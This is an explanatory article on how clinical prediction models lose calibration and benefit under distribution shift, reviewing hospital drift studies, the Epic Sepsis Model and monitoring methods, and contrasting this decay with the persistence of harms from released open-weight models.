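# How AI benefits decay under distribution shift while harms persist

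## What decays, what persists, and how each is measured

Machine-learning models learn from past data. A hospital risk score that estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is trained on the records of earlier patients. It works well as long as new patients, treatments and laboratory tests resemble the ones in those records, but over time they stop doing so. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. To keep the score useful, a hospital has to pay for staff time, monitoring, recalibration and retraining.

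A harmful capability may need no such spending by its maker. If a company publishes a model for download and the model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, people who have a copy can go on running it for years without the company's help, and the company cannot stop them. The two cases suggest that, in general, the benefits of AI decay unless somebody maintains them, while the harms persist without maintenance. If that is right, anyone who weighs benefits against harms by their size on release day will judge releases too favorably.

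A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, copy, alter and run. (People often call such models "open source", but most developers keep the training code and data to themselves.) With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse a request or shut an account. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of the ability to withdraw access and monitor use among the distinctive properties of open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

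### How the world moves away from a model

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs (age, blood pressure, test results) and Y for the outcome it predicts (sepsis or no sepsis). Distribution shift is a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, divides these shifts into the usual three kinds.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on elderly patients may be used on younger ones. The relationship between patients' features and outcomes is unchanged, but the training data included few younger patients, so the model may have learned that relationship poorly for them.

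Label shift is a change in how often an outcome occurs, P(Y), while patients with the outcome and patients without it each look the same as before. It happens during an outbreak or when a score is moved between hospitals. Guan and colleagues give the example of a score from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis being used at another where 20% do. The background odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, so by Bayes' rule every patient's true odds are 2.25 times what the score implies. A patient scored at 30% therefore has a risk of about 49%.

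Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia. Afterwards, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes, the same patches might mean COVID-19.

Real events rarely fit only one of these categories. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* reasonably classes a laboratory's new instruments as a change in the input data, but if a new instrument reads 5% high, there is also concept drift, because a given reading means something different from before.

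Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether developers can prepare a model for shift in advance by predicting its future weights from its past ones, on tasks from news summaries to satellite images. No method consistently beat using the most recently trained model. Their models were small by current standards (up to 770 million parameters), but the difficulty they identify has little to do with size, because without further assumptions the future can differ from the past in any way. This is a fairly strong argument that keeping a model up to date requires repeatedly acquiring fresh data.

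The changes described so far would happen even if the model did not exist. An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who changes behaviour in response to the system meant to stop them. Card fraud involves both kinds of change. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) treats seasonal shopping as covariate shift, provided that fraudsters' strategies stay the same, and reports that concept drift is the kind discussed most in the fraud literature. Shoppers who buy more in December are not trying to fool the detector, but a thief who finds that it blocks large purchases and switches to small ones is, and the detector is weak on those small purchases. Retraining it then gives the thief a reason to change tactics again. Because the model's own success is part of the cause of this drift, a decay rate from a hospital is poor guidance for a fraud department.

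### Ranking, calibration and benefit

The most common measure of a risk model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a random patient who had the event a higher risk than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can stay high even when the risk estimates are far too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model has an AUROC of 0.91, and doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%. If every estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no estimate could exceed 1%, so the model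 would advise against advanced surgery for every woman.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk will have the event. A common summary is the calibration slope, which compares the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real risks and is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A model that overstates everyone's odds by the same factor can still have a slope of 1, so evaluators also compare the average prediction with the overall event rate.

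This matters for measuring decay because a model's calibration can worsen while its ranking of patients holds steady. Under pure label shift, the AUROC stays the same because it compares sick patients with healthy ones, and only the proportion of each has changed. Calibration, however, worsens for everyone. Guan and colleagues cite work on acute kidney injury models that found a similar pattern over nine years. The ranking held steady while calibration drifted, so a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

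Even a well-calibrated model benefits people only when it leads someone to make a better decision. In *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models of heart-disease risk with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other has the slightly higher AUROC but overestimates risk, and it selects 206. Many of the extra men would take treatment even though their actual risk is below the threshold.

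*Net benefit* counts the patients a model rightly flags and subtracts the ones it wrongly flags, weighted according to the risk threshold for acting. A doctor who operates at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true detection. Net benefit reflects the actual benefit to patients better than the AUROC does, but it still assumes that staff act on the flags. A score that nurses have learned to ignore no longer helps patients, even if it is still accurate. Accuracy can also fall without changing any decisions if the new errors are all among patients far from the threshold.

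### Decay rates and half-lives

To compare a hospital score with a leaked attack tool, some common unit is necessary. The *decay rate*, written λ, is the fraction of a yearly benefit or harm that disappears per unit of time. If the rate is constant, a benefit that starts at B₀ per year has shrunk after t years to

$$B(t) = B_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the *half-life*, the time in which half is lost, is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.693 divided by the decay rate. A rate of 0.35 per year gives a half-life of almost exactly two years. (The loss over the first full year is 30%, a little under 35%, because the rate applies to an amount that is already shrinking.) The same λ can go into a present value, the sum of future benefits or harms with later ones weighted less.

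The half-life formula is convenient, but it can mislead when decay is abrupt. If a hospital replaces its record system over a weekend, a model can break by Monday, and a half-life fitted to that history won't describe performance either before or after the change. The choice of quantity also matters. An AUROC that falls from 0.80 to 0.65 has dropped by about a fifth, but the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. The loss of benefit may be larger or smaller than either figure.

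### Three meanings of "harms persist"

The word "persist" is ambiguous when applied to harms. It can refer to the *persistence of copies*, meaning whether people can still obtain the released model or tool. It can refer to *effectiveness*, meaning how much the capability can still do against today's targets and defences. It can also refer to *added harm*, which policy writers call marginal risk, meaning the harm that would not have happened without this particular release.

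A model's availability, its effectiveness and the harm it adds can change at very different rates. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model that can write a working attack on one popular mail server. On the day of release, 40% of those servers have the flaw that the attack exploits. Administrators install the fix, and three years later 2% do. Every copy of the model still runs. If the model's effectiveness is proportional to the share of servers that are vulnerable, its effectiveness has fallen twentyfold, with a decay rate of about 1.0 per year and a half-life of eight months. The harm the model adds may have ended sooner. If another developer published an equally capable model six months after the first, an attacker without the first model would have used the second from then on.

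The evidence for permanence is strongest for copies of models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real barrier to many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science. Motivated users can still find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

Whether a harmful capability stays effective depends on whether its target changes. Software gets patched but human biology doesn't, although the defences around it can improve. Tse and colleagues, for example, count compulsory screening of DNA orders among the measures that raise a society's ability to withstand misuse. A released capability may also become more effective for a while, because a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards or train it further for a harmful task, then publish the result for people who could not have done the work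 themselves.

Added harm is the hardest to measure. Tse and colleagues hold that a release adds minimal risk if it repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That seems right for a single release but can mislead over a series. In the mail-server case, each of the two models adds almost nothing given the other, yet attackers have an ability they would lack if neither developer had published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a related warning that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looked acceptable by itself.

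### Who makes the claim, and what would test it

The claims that AI's benefits decay and that its harms persist come largely from different groups. Researchers in clinical computing have argued the first for years. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* says that as clinical environments evolve, a model's "predictive accuracy and associated utility deteriorate over time", so hospitals should plan for maintenance from the start. *Validation is not enough*, a study of hospital models left unchanged after deployment, also argues against treating one successful validation as lasting proof.

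In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (November 2026), Adam Mcmurchie argues that AI's harms will persist because safety improvements do not reach back to older models. Mcmurchie predicts that by 2035 it will be trivial to get past the safeguards of today's Claude Fable 5.2, while some of what such a model can do, above all in biology, will be as deadly as it is now. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5.2, which is a closed model, but the essay's concern extends to an open equivalent that might appear next year. Such a release is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Mcmurchie describes the harms themselves, such as an attack that disables a country's air traffic control, as guesses. The essay makes a good case that copies and weak safeguards will last, but it does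 not measure effectiveness or added harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

Evidence for the full claim would have to show that unmaintained beneficial systems lose much of their benefit, not just some AUROC, within a few years. It would also have to show that released capabilities of similar age still work against current targets and still give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. A released tool that still circulates but has hardly anything left to attack would count against the claim. So would models that stay useful for years without maintenance, and Guan and colleagues cite hospital mortality models that remained effective for more than a year after training.

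The comparison also has to treat upkeep the same way for benefits and harms. A criminal who retrains a downloaded model or points it at new targets is maintaining it, even though the developer pays nothing for that work. A hospital or security team can download the same model and keep it just as permanently. Comparing a hospital score that no one maintains with an attack tool that its users keep improving would make harms look more durable than benefits, whether or not they inherently are.

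## Four hospital models left unchanged for up to two years

Hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they use, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb et al., 2026). *Validation is not enough* (PLOS Digital Health, July 2026) is an exception. Georgy Kopanitsa of the Almazov medical research centre in St Petersburg followed four AI systems that one large healthcare organisation was using on real patients. For 18 to 24 months, nobody retrained the models, changed their inputs or moved their alarm thresholds.

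The systems made about 1.8 million predictions in that time. A deterioration system made 1.24 million of them, using health records to estimate whether an inpatient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. A sepsis system made 410,000 and raised live alerts in the emergency department and on the wards. A diagnosis system that supported specialists in outpatient clinics made 96,000. An imaging system made 68,000, using measurements from CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days.

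Each model had met the organisation's acceptance criteria on its validation data. Kopanitsa compared those results with the model's results in the first six months of use and in the remaining period.

| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
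| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Imaging | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope fell in all four systems by more than sampling error would explain. AUROC clearly fell in three, but the diagnosis system's drop of 0.02 is small enough to be chance.

Some of this loss may have been present at launch rather than caused by later decay. Kopanitsa repeated the early comparison using the first three months and the first nine months. The average loss of slope was 0.08 over three months, 0.11 over six and 0.14 over nine. If the models had started with no loss and worsened steadily, the six-month average would be about twice the three-month one. The figures fit better with a sudden loss of about 0.05 at launch, followed by about 0.02 a month. That estimate is rough, because each average has a margin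 of error of 0.03 or 0.04, but it suggests that live use differed from the test data from the first day.

### Why calibration failed before ranking

Predictions can become too extreme without changing how patients are ranked, so the slope can drop while the AUROC stays the same. This is why Kopanitsa calls the failure silent. After six months, a hospital that tracked only the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis systems would have seen it fall by 0.01 in each, while both slopes fell by 0.13.

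It is tempting to conclude that calibration and ranking broke separately, one after the other. A simple calculation suggests that they may have decayed together. Suppose that drift only adds random error to a model's scores, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Suppose also that the scores follow bell curves of equal width among patients who have the outcome and patients who don't. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Then

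$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Random error widens both curves. The slope shrinks in proportion to their variance, but d shrinks only in proportion to their standard deviation, so if the slope falls to a fraction k of its old value, d falls to √k of its own.

For the deterioration system, k is 0.70 and √k is 0.84, which implies an AUROC of 0.78, matching the value Kopanitsa observed. The same calculation gives 0.76 for the sepsis system (0.75 observed) and 0.82 for the diagnosis system (0.82 observed). A single process could therefore explain the declines in both slope and AUROC in these three systems, with the slope being the more sensitive measure of it.

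The imaging system's AUROC fell further than random error would explain. It ended at 0.79 rather than 0.84, and had already lost 0.03 in the first six months. Something else must have worsened its ranking. Kopanitsa points to changes in the radiology workflow and to software that failed to extract some measurements from the scans.

### What a slope of 0.71 does to one patient's risk

If the deterioration system gives a patient a 40% risk in the later period, working out the real risk requires two assumptions. The first is that real log-odds are a straight-line function of predicted log-odds, with a slope of 0.71. The second is that the model is still right about a patient at the average risk, which was about 9%.

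The predicted odds are 0.67 and the odds at average risk are 0.099, so the model gives this patient 6.7 times the odds at average risk. With a slope of 0.71, the real ratio is 6.7 raised to the power 0.71, which is 3.9. The real odds are therefore about 0.38, which is a risk of about 28%. By the same calculation, a patient with a predicted risk of 3% has a real risk of about 4%.

The second assumption is the weaker one. Kopanitsa also reports a calibration intercept of −0.36 for this period, but doesn't say how it was fitted. Van Calster and colleagues define the intercept with the slope held at 1. If Kopanitsa did the same, the predictions were too high on average, and this patient's real risk is probably a little under 28%. If the intercept and slope came from a single equation, the real risk is 34%, which is still below the predicted 40%.

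### Missing data, late data and other causes

Kopanitsa tested which changes were associated with the falling slopes. The candidates included changes in patients (their demographics and how often the outcome occurred) and in the data supply (the share of expected inputs missing at prediction time, how late data arrived, and which inputs were available).

The data-supply measures tracked the decline much better than the patient measures did. In the deterioration system, an increase of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The figure for demographics was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Kopanitsa also pooled the systems, leaving out each one in turn. The data-supply measures explained an additional 21 to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5 to 7% for the patient measures.

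Missing and outdated inputs are a plausible mechanism. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the inputs that went missing most were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. A model that receives a four-hour-old blood pressure in place of a current one still gives it full weight, although it is weaker evidence, so the prediction is too extreme. If doctors used to order a certain blood test only for patients they were worried about, the model may also have learned that a missing result means low risk. That is no longer true when results go missing because the laboratory is slow. This is concept drift, and it can happen even when the mix of patients stays the same.

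The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because each system supplied at most 24 monthly readings and any two things that worsen over time will be correlated. The case is stronger because the pooled analysis accounted for time, and because missing and late data tended to increase before calibration fell. The weak result for patients may not generalize, since the share who deteriorated ranged only from 8.7% to 9.1%, too little variation to explain much.

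Patients and diseases do change elsewhere. In the nine-year study of kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues describe, calibration worsened because the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed. Abdelqader and colleagues also list new laboratory equipment and changes in how staff code diagnoses as sources of shift. A coding change is particularly awkward because it alters both some of the inputs and the outcome used to judge the model.

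A model can also appear to get worse because staff act on its scores and prevent the outcomes it predicts. If nurses respond to high deterioration scores and keep some of those patients out of intensive care, patients with high scores will deteriorate less often than predicted, and the slope will fall below 1 even if the model is as good as before. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. It could explain part of the decline, since the two systems that prompted staff to act, for deterioration and sepsis, had the largest drops in slope. But most of the effect would probably appear soon after launch, and these slopes kept falling. Calibration also had no clear relation to how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts.

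### From a lost AUROC to lost benefit

How much did patients lose? Net benefit, the measure used in decision-curve analysis, comes closest to an answer. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula as

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times p - (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p) \times w$$

Here p is the share of patients who have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly does not flag. The weight w is the odds at the risk threshold for acting, which are 1/9 for a threshold of 10% and 2/3 for 40%. Net benefit is measured in correctly flagged patients, so a value of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 real cases among 100 patients with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero,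 so a model with a negative net benefit is worse than using no model.

The example below applies the formula to 1,000 hypothetical inpatients, 90 of whom will deteriorate. As in the deterioration system, random error lowers the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 and the slope from 1 to 0.71.

Suppose first that a ward gives an extra nurse visit to every patient whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Before the drift, the model flags 64 of the 90 patients who will deteriorate and 210 of the 910 who won't, for a net benefit of 64 − 210/9, or about 41 per 1,000 patients. After the drift, it flags 61 and 243, and the net benefit falls to 34, a loss of about a sixth.

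The hospital might also use the same score to decide whom to move to intensive care, acting when the predicted risk reaches 40%. Per 1,000 patients, the model flags 18 correctly and 15 wrongly before the drift, for a net benefit of about 8. After the drift it flags 22 correctly but 34 wrongly, so the same loss of AUROC brings the net benefit slightly below zero. About half of this decline comes from miscalibration, because many predictions above 40% are now too high. Correcting the calibration would bring the net benefit back to nearly 4.

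The loss of benefit can also be nil, if the drift only reshuffles patients whose predicted risk is already below 10%.

Kopanitsa did not report net benefit or measure what happened to patients, so nobody can tell which of these cases applies to the four systems. The table does provide enough data to estimate a decay rate for ranking. By the middle of the later period, 12 to 15 months after launch, the sepsis system had lost 17% of its advantage over guessing. If the rate is constant, the half-life of that advantage is four to five years, compared with three to four for the imaging system and more than ten for the diagnosis system. Judged by ranking alone, this decay is too slow to support the idea that unmaintained models soon become worthless. The case for fast decay depends on calibration and on decisions made at high thresholds.

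These rates come from one institution, and Kopanitsa warns against treating them as universal. The systems are also anonymous, so the results are hard for outsiders to check. Kopanitsa excluded any system that the organisation retrained or whose thresholds it changed. That is the right choice for learning what happens without upkeep, but it may have removed the worst cases, since staff may step in first where a model is visibly failing.

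### Two German hospitals where ranking held steady

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in a larger study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They used 189,775 cases from a community hospital in Nürtingen and 180,976 from a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. For each hospital, they trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on data from earlier years, then tested them on data from later years (2018 to 2021 in Nürtingen and 2019 to 2021 in Bad Oeynhausen).

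None of the six models showed a significant difference in AUROC between any two test years. The sepsis model in Nürtingen scored 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and the score of the one in Bad Oeynhausen rose from 0.974 to 0.984. The pandemic caused no visible break in performance, although Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention a hospital elsewhere that had to switch off a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled.

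Calibration was less steady, shifting for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen. The share of patients flagged by the Nürtingen sepsis model also rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the likely reason is that patient records had grown longer and contained more observations, a kind of drift that has little to do with illness.

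Their conclusion that the models remained as useful as before is too optimistic. It rests on net benefit not differing significantly between years, and a significance test can easily miss a loss as large as the sepsis model's. That model raised an alert at a risk of 2.67%, a threshold at which one false alarm counts about 1/36 as much as a real case. By 2021 there were 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients than in 2018. The share of missed cases was stable, so nearly all of the extra alerts were false, and they reduced net benefit by the equivalent of about 1.5 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients. That is close to a tenth of the 16.6 per 1,000 that a perfect model would achieve. Vickers and colleagues argue that significance is the wrong criterion here anyway, since someone choosing between two options should usually take the one with the higher expected benefit.

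Even so, ranking held up better in Germany than in Kopanitsa's four systems. The most convincing explanation is when the researchers scored the models. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues ran theirs on stored records and judged each prediction at the end of the hospital stay, when late results had arrived and staff had filled in most gaps. Kopanitsa used only the data each system had at the moment of prediction. If missing and late data caused much of the decline, the German study would not have detected it.

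Sepsis is also easy to recognise at the end of a stay. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues removed inputs that revealed the diagnosis, such as ones that usually appear after doctors suspect the condition. But they took the sepsis and delirium diagnoses from discharge codes, which don't record when the illness began, and they concede that some correct alerts may have come after it started. Such alerts could partly explain the AUROCs above 0.95.

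The comparisons differed too. The German team compared test years with one another, so a sudden loss of performance between development and first use would not have counted as change. The team also deliberately included incomplete records in training, which should make a model more tolerant of gaps and may have contributed to the stability. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the health-software company whose models they were testing. These points don't refute the finding, but they limit it to the relation between full records and diagnoses, which mostly didn't change over a few years. Guan and colleagues cite a British study of five models of cardiac surgery risk that did find strong evidence of decline between 2012 and 2019.

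### The Epic Sepsis Model: poor from the start

A model that performs badly in a hospital has not necessarily decayed. Epic Systems, an American health-records company, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers in Michigan then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

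Those hospitalisations date from the model's first two years on the market, so its performance had little time to decay. The bigger problem was that Epic's developers had set the onset of sepsis at the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) makes the same point about a later evaluation of 77,000 adults. The model looked accurate when researchers counted predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time an alert is of little use.

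More recent data also count against the idea that a good model deteriorated over time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model silently at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Michigan was one of the four, so the model ranked patients there at least as well in the winter of 2024–25 as it had in 2018–19. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so the model's actual performance may have changed somewhat in either direction.

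The model's performance varied far more between hospitals than over time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled the outside evaluations and found an AUROC of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Showing decay requires an earlier measurement from the same site, with the same outcome definition and scoring method, so a company's figures from three other sites cannot serve as the baseline. Kopanitsa had a baseline that met these requirements.

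Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits at the four health systems, better than the original at every site. The new version still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A weak model can also stay in use if replacing it takes work, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out.

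There is little evidence yet on whether the second version decays. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on local patients from early 2023 and tested it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024. They detected no week-by-week drift in ranking or precision, but they did not look for drift in calibration. Less than six months is also a short time to look for decay, since the AUROC of Kopanitsa's sepsis system fell by only 0.01 in its first six months.

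In the latest evaluation, a June 2026 preprint, the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on how it was scored. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They first used one score per hospitalisation, taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they checked the model every hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

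That gap of 0.24 is more than three times the largest AUROC loss in any of Kopanitsa's systems, and none of it comes from the passage of time. A hospital that changed its scoring method between two audits could easily mistake the difference for decay, or overlook real decay that it hides. Alert settings also affect the score. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alarms, the hourly AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because early false alarms had muted later alerts that would have been right.

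## Detecting and repairing drift in seven hospitals

Kopanitsa's four systems show what happens when nobody maintains a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Toronto, tested how early a hospital can notice such drift and how much of the lost performance it can recover. The researchers used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general internal medicine wards at seven hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model estimated whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs that included laboratory tests and imaging reports. They trained it on data up to 2018, then replayed 2019 and 2020 as if the model were in use, without affecting anyone's care.

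### Spotting a shift before the outcomes are known

A hospital can compute an AUROC or a calibration slope only once it knows its patients' outcomes. When the outcome is rare, the hospital must wait a long time for enough cases, because the precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the number of patients who had the outcome. By a standard approximation, distinguishing an AUROC of 0.77 from a baseline of 0.80 takes roughly 300 such patients, or about 18,000 admissions at the Nürtingen hospital's sepsis rate of 1.7%.

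Subasri and colleagues therefore built a monitor that needs no outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Choose two sets of records to compare, such as an earlier and a later period.
2. Run both sets through a classifier trained on the first one, and keep only its predicted probabilities. This condenses several days of measurements into one risk estimate per patient.
3. Test whether the two sets of predictions have the same distribution.
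4. Repeat the test with more and more patients, to learn how many it takes to reveal the shift.
5. Slide a 14-day window across the records, one day at a time, to find out when the shift happened.

The test in step 3 uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*. If s and s′ are predictions for two patients from the first set, t and t′ are predictions for two from the second, and k is a score for how similar two predictions are, then

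$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)]$$

The result is zero if patients from different sets resemble each other as much as patients from the same set do, and it grows as the sets become more different. Subasri and colleagues chose this method after adding artificial shifts to the records and comparing how well several methods detected them.

Without outcomes, the monitor can detect changes in P(X) but not pure concept drift, however it is tuned. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose test results look the same as before. The inputs and predictions don't change, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though every risk estimate is now twice as high as it should be. The monitor also can't show whether a shift does any harm. Subasri and colleagues had to go back to the recorded deaths to establish that.

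### Which changes did damage

Some of the shifts came from moving a model between hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but moving a community-trained model to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over.

Changes in laboratory testing had less predictable effects. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, staff ordered fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) and fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots), and the monitor detected both changes. After the drop in BNP tests, the AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the drop in D-dimer tests, it fell by 0.16 among those with digestive diseases and by 0.11 among those with tumours. These losses are far larger than any Kopanitsa found for a whole system,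 though they are rough estimates for subgroups. They also fit Kopanitsa's finding that the supply of data can matter more than the mix of patients.

The length of the period compared can affect whether a shift is detected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with the time before it, but the 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown.

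### How much retraining recovered

*Transfer learning* takes a model trained in one place and trains it further on data from another. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. The gain at community hospitals was 0.05 when the initial training used only community data, but this difference is well within the margin of error. Further training on community data steadily worsened the model's performance at academic hospitals. A hospital group may therefore need to maintain several versions of one model, which multiplies the work.

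*Continual learning* means updating a model on new data after deployment. Subasri and colleagues got the best results by updating the model on the latest 60 days of data when the monitor detected a shift, rather than on a fixed schedule. Longer training made the model lose older patterns that still mattered.

They report that during the pandemic these updates gave an AUROC 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. That gain is hard to believe because the AUROCs they give for individual disease groups in 2019–20 lie between 0.75 and 0.87. Even if the updated model had scored 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The updates plausibly helped, but the reported gain can't be used to estimate how much benefit upkeep restores.

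*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives a more believable figure, from a six-year replay of emergency-department data. Its model, which predicted which patients would need a bed, averaged an AUROC of 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 when retrained every six months, and 0.892 when retrained every three months, so retraining more often than every six months did not help. The larger problem was forecasting the number of beds needed, not ranking patients. Without retraining, the model's average daily error in forecasting beds was 0.04 on its training data and 7.42 in the replay, even though its AUROC was slightly higher in the replay.

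Retraining can also make a model worse. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating a model that predicts weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in young people with diabetes. Retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, worked best. Retraining only on the newest batch made the predictions less stable and widened the gaps between social groups. In some periods, not updating the model was no worse than other options.

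This seems to contradict the Toronto result, where recent data worked best. The results probably differ because the Toronto team adjusted a model already trained on years of records, while Bilionis and colleagues trained their newest-batch model from scratch. Their 496 participants were spread over four datasets with six batches each, or about 20 people per batch.

### What upkeep takes

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring at Stanford Health Care into checking that the software runs, that its predictions stay accurate, and that it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each system has a written plan that sets out what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. The software checks include looking for problems caused by changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT,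 which would catch some of the broken data feeds that Kopanitsa described.

*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a protocol for monitoring a tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The monitor raises an alert if, for instance, sensitivity falls below 55% or specificity below 90%. Staff retrain the model every six months and after every alert, and they release the new version only if it ranks recent samples at least as well as the old one. *High Time for Pathology AI*, by contrast, advises retraining only after staff have found the cause of a problem. That is sensible when the cause is a faulty data feed, because a model retrained to work around the fault would fail again once someone repaired the feed.

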